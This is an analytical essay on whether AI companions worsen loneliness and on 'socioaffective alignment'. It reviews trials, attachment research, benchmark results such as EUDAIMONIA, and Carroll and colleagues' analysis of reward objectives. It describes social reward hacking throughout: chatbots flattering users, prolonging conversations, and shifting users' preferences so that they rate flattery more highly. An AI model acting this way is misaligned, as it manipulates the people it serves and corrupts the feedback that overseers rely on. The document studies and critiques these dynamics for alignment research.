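AI companions tend to help users in short experiments. Moen's *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), a research summary published by an app company, reports that a brief session eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The farewell study's researchers also found a benefit in earlier work and attributed it to the feeling of being heard. This short-term relief is compatible with the month-long trial, where mood also improved after conversations but the improvement wore off.

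A longer trial with a different comparison gave a less favourable result. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned nearly 300 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI companion or write one sentence a day in a journal. According to a blog account of the trial, SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), only those who had texted a student felt less lonely after two weeks, and the companion did no better than the journal.

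The trials by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues are also limited in what they can show about loneliness, because they mainly compare a friendly chatbot with a reserved one. If talking to any chatbot made people slightly lonelier, the effect would appear in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal it.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising than the one-day group. The difference in loneliness was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.03), and it persisted two weeks after participants resumed using AI.

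Of these participants, 84.4% used AI most often for productivity, not company. Some said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Apparently, an assistant can reduce human contact just by being useful, without flattery or intimacy, and this is not social reward hacking. Chen and Hiniker cite another 2026 trial in which AI companions took time and energy away from human relationships, but only for some groups.

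Another problem with studies of heavy users is that people choose how much to use a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, run jointly by OpenAI and MIT. *When the market asks no price* cites its finding that people who used ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness. This is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

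The same difficulty affects *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The researchers surveyed 1,131 users of the companion service Character.AI and analysed chats that 244 of them shared. Users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). This does not establish that the companions lowered their well-being, because people with few friends and low spirits have more reason than most to confide in a chatbot.

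Following the same people over time helps establish whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Moen reports that more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and that lonelier people turned to chatbots more. This is consistent with a self-reinforcing cycle, although a third factor, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, could cause both.

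### Attachment and addiction

Researchers also disagree about what to call these bonds. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe people addicted to role-play, artificial companions or endless questions and answers. According to Neuroscience News, they analysed hundreds of users' accounts and matched them to standard markers of behavioural addiction, including damaged relationships and failed attempts to quit.

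*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports a more cautious conclusion from a review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The review examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that none established either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to the other party, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore and suffers when separated. Addiction requires loss of control, neglect of other priorities or continued use despite real harm, so relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not enough to meet either definition.

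The two findings conflict less than they seem to. People who write about their own addiction do so because something went wrong, so their accounts can show that severe cases exist but not that ordinary users are at risk. The reviewers had lost the records of their original search, and they do not present the 12 studies as exhaustive. The review's definitions still help interpret the month-long trial. Participants who felt sad when the week's chats ended met part of one criterion for attachment. The trial recorded no loss of control over use, because the researchers set the schedule and paid participants to follow it.

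## What socioaffective alignment would require

A developer who wants to avoid social reward hacking still has to decide what a system should aim for. Kirk and colleagues set out three dilemmas that arise within a single user, rather than a formula, and tie each dilemma to a need from Basic Psychological Needs Theory, which holds that well-being depends on competence, autonomy and relatedness.

### Three dilemmas

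The conflict between a person's present and future selves concerns competence, the experience of mastering a task. An assistant that does a job right away pleases the user but may leave them less able to do it themselves. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. An assistant designed to preserve that expertise would sometimes make the specialists work through a case alone, which they might resent when busy. Kirk and colleagues ask how much weight later well-being should get against present comfort but don't propose an answer.

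The second dilemma concerns autonomy, the ability to make choices that are truly one's own. Suppose a woman discusses her job with an assistant every day for a year and then decides to retrain as a lawyer. The assistant may have helped her discover an ambition or may have given her one, and she may be unable to tell which. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that how people see their own personality can shift towards a chatbot's traits without their noticing. But an assistant that avoided all influence would be of little use to her, since good advice also changes what people want.

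The third dilemma is between AI companionship and human ties, and it concerns the need for relatedness, the experience of belonging. A widower whose AI companion comforts him every evening may feel less lonely but also stop going to his weekly card game. Kirk and colleagues worry that a companion that never argues could leave people less able to handle compromise and conflict. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users over time, found that heavier engagement with companions was associated with less in-person contact and lower well-being later. This association doesn't show that the companions caused the decline. Much also depends on what the companion replaces, because a widower who had no card game to give up would lose less human contact.

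### Why a longer horizon is not enough

Judging a system over a longer period, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o episode, works when the harm eventually shows up in users' own judgments, but fails when the system changes the people making those judgments. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give clickbait as an example of a harm that a longer period can reveal. Clickbait wins a click today but erodes users' trust in the site, so a recommendation system trained over a longer period can learn to avoid it.

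Suppose a novelist shows her drafts to a chatbot in two sessions. On reflection, she values a session of candid criticism at 6 and a session of flattery at 4. But because flattery is pleasant, she rates it 7 at the time and criticism 6. Now suppose flattery also changes her, and she comes to value it at 8.

| Who judges the two sessions | Candour | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| The user, rating each session on the spot | 12 | 14 |
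| The user as she was at the start, on reflection | 12 | 8 |
| The user that each course produces | 12 | 16 |

If her values stayed the same, the developer could correct the misleading ratings by asking for her considered opinion, which would favour candour by 12 to 8. Once flattery has changed her values, her considered opinion favours flattery by 16 to 12, and she is neither confused nor lying when she gives it. The developer would therefore get a different answer depending on whether they asked before or after her values changed.

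Adding sessions can make the problem worse. Suppose the developer counts each session at the value she places on it at the time, and the change happens after the first. Two sessions of flattery are then worth 4 + 8 = 12, the same as two of candour. With three sessions, flattery is worth 20 and candour 18, and the gap grows by 2 with each further session. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases in which a person can change only once and cannot change back. If the changed person's long-run average reward is higher than any available without the change, then over a long enough period the highest-scoring strategy always changes them.

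### Eight answers to the question of which self counts

Standard training methods assume a single reward function, R. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions:

R_θ(s, a, s′)

R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that a person with preferences θ places on an action a that turns situation s into situation s′. θ also covers beliefs and emotions, since these affect the person's judgement. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation. In the novelist's case, R_θ for a session of flattery is 4 at first and 8 later, so an instruction to maximise her reward must specify which θ to use.

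Carroll and colleagues compare eight natural ways to specify it and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Excuses any influence that the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in old preferences and blocks growth |
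| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still permit unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, counting only the next step | Permits influence that pays off immediately, such as clickbait |
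| Privileged reward | One set that someone has picked as correct | Requires a contested choice, and can still permit unwanted influence |
| Unambiguous benefit ("ParetoUD") | Every set the person could come to have | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Holding the novelist's original preferences fixed can go badly wrong, even though it looks like the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. Ordinary preference-based training is closer to final reward, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them.

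The mathematics alone can't determine which influence is acceptable. If "piano practice" replaced "flattery" in the novelist's case, the same numbers would fit someone who grows to love the piano, and few people would object to a teacher who caused that change.

Carroll and colleagues use toy examples, which show that each objective fails in some cases but not how often it would fail in practice. They also assume the system knows the person's preferences and how these would change. They point out that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect information. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people regularly help one another in acceptable ways without having solved the problem.

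### Proposed remedies

Kirk and colleagues end their paper with a three-part research agenda. They want studies of real interactions in natural settings that treat users' psychological responses as central to AI safety research. The four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots was a step in this direction, although its setting was artificial.

They also want a formal account of when an AI system's actions influence a person. Under a definition Carroll and colleagues had already proposed, a system influences someone if that person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition covers a good teacher as well as a manipulator, so it doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. It also requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to do for a single user.

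The third part is oversight that flags worrying patterns early and helps users recognise dynamics they would reject if they knew about them. A companion app might show the widower that he has talked to it on 28 of the last 30 evenings, up from 12 the month before, and let him decide what to do about it. But the app would have to analyse intimate conversations, and a less scrupulous company could use the same analysis to find its most attached customers.

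Another remedy is deliberate friction, such as making users attempt a problem before they see the answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest this as a way to keep people from losing their abilities. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) distinguishes friction that directs effort towards the task or the user's own reasoning from friction that only makes a chatbot unpleasant. The researchers chose six designs to test and dropped several others that mainly obstructed people, including some that made replies too hard to read.

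Friction can also come from the content of a reply. Compton and Nagendran (2026) argue in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* that feedback should vary with what the user does, because people learn social skills from the reactions they get. If a user tells a chatbot only that it did a bad job, a sycophantic system apologises. The system they propose would say it is willing to improve but needs to know what went wrong, as a colleague might. It could still give praise when praise is due. Compton and Nagendran also warn that such a system might criticise too much, misread other cultures' ways of talking, or teach people to please the model instead of other people.

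In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) consider how a relationship with an AI companion could end well. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left their owner without dying. Knox and colleagues suggest that a similarly happy ending might make parting from an AI companion less distressing.

### A well-being mode

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed proposal, that every provider should offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose whether the model acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks problems through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the model pushes back, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and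 the user could overrule it or switch roles. The ordinary approval-trained assistant would remain available for work such as coding and summarising, where users can judge success immediately.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the need with someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but after several weeks of it the user may still be avoiding an honest look at the situation. The researchers propose three kinds of training signal that might reveal this, in rising order of cost:

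- Raters or software could score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty and keeping emotional support separate from agreement.
- A second model could learn to predict from part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out, which would give the main model more frequent feedback.
- Developers could compare whole conversations by their later results, and prefer those that left people with less regret or greater clarity.

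Anderson and colleagues argue that product design alone would not be enough. A coach mode added to a model trained to please would work against that training, and its effect might wear off as the developer kept optimising the model. They have not built the mode, so there is no evidence yet of how many people would choose it or whether it would help them.

### Measuring the behaviour

Tests of models' social behaviour already exist. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a design code with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. Under the code, chatbots should be open about not being human, protect intimacy between people and avoid prolonging conversations beyond what users came for. The researchers turned the code into nine requirements that a judge can check in a single reply, such as bans on unsolicited praise and on inventing a personal life. They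 then searched a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations for opening messages likely to provoke violations. The final test has 3,147 checks across 969 messages, about a third of them unaltered and the rest rewritten by AI.

Among 26 models, Grok-4.7 had the lowest violation rate at 13.8%, compared with 19.2% for GPT-6-Astra and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5, although both are more capable in general. Grok-3, which xAI released 19 months before Grok-4.7, had a violation rate of 67.3%, so a developer can evidently improve this behaviour quickly. Even Grok-4.7 failed 53.1% of the checks on whether it made clear that it was an AI when users seemed to be treating it as a person. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made almost no difference to its score.

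These rates do not measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues kept only messages that had led at least one older model to break a rule. They also describe a violation as behaviour that earlier research links to risk, so a violation need not have harmed anyone. The test leaves out the parts of the code that concern long-term use, such as support for time limits, so it covers the social cues in the definition of social reward hacking but not the damage to long-term well-being.

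### Objections and replies

A system that challenges people for their own good could be called paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and be able to override it. This reply largely succeeds, because an adult who asks for a coach has agreed to be challenged. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, but the present default already steers them towards whatever earns approval.

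But the power to override weakens the protection. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. If the override always works, her earlier instruction has no force, but if it doesn't, the assistant is refusing a competent adult. Knox and colleagues make the same point about giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. Alice could perhaps agree in advance to an hour's delay before any override takes effect, which would give some weight to both instructions. The opt-in also does little for people who don't know they need it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described flattering models as objective, and someone who believes that has no reason to opt in.

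Another objection is that data on well-being arrive too slowly, and too rarely, to train a model. Anderson and colleagues propose voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later, using established questionnaires on life satisfaction and flourishing. In the trial where ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks, Zhao and colleagues asked participants about their basic psychological needs, including competence and autonomy. When the break ended, the two-week group felt no more competent or autonomous than the one-day group, but two weeks later it scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on each measure. A study that stopped at the end of the break would have missed this. But only 442 of the 625 participants answered the later survey, and developers can't learn which of a model's behaviors to change from a comparison between using AI and avoiding it.

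*Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests measuring immediate shifts in users' sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness as a faster substitute. This risks recreating the original problem, because flattery can make people feel competent straight away. Even a late follow-up is weak if it is limited to satisfaction, because the system may have changed the person answering. Questions about events outside the chat, such as whether the user finished the novel or made up with a sister, are harder to distort. Follow-ups are therefore a good way to test a finished model, but they are not yet a practical training signal.

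The reply to the commercial objection is weaker. A firm that gives users less of what they enjoy may lose them to a competitor. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) replies that AI companies treat sycophancy as a defect once it appears, and that its wider harms could create pressure for change. This is convincing for a company that sells a useful assistant, but not for one whose income depends on time spent with a companion. The history of recommendation systems is also discouraging. Denton and colleagues recount how platforms moved from counting clicks to pursuing "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back. A companion app could likewise claim to promote well-being while measuring whether users return. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode optimises for, which would help outsiders notice this but wouldn't remove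 the incentive to do it.

Critics can fairly say that Kirk and colleagues name a goal without giving a training objective or a pass mark. Other researchers have supplied parts of an objective. *RLHS* (2025) trains a model on feedback that takes simulated consequences into account, so a reply that pleases at first but turns out badly earns less reward. This suits cases where the consequence is a plain fact, such as a product lacking a feature the buyer needed. It helps less when the system changes what the person wants, because the person then judges the outcome by their changed wants, as in the last row of the novelist's table.

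There is also no pass mark. EUDAIMONIA ranks models without setting a passing score, and *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a broader attempt to measure AI's effects on people, concedes that no definitive list of the relevant human outcomes is possible. Knox and colleagues come closest to a standard, counting a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. A long randomised trial could make the first comparison, but the second has no fixed end point because someone can always propose a better design.

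The criticism therefore holds, though the work of Carroll and colleagues suggests that no paper could have fully answered it, because every objective they examined involves a contestable choice about whose preferences count. A developer can still make that choice openly by stating whether a companion serves the wishes its users had when they started using it or the wishes they have now.
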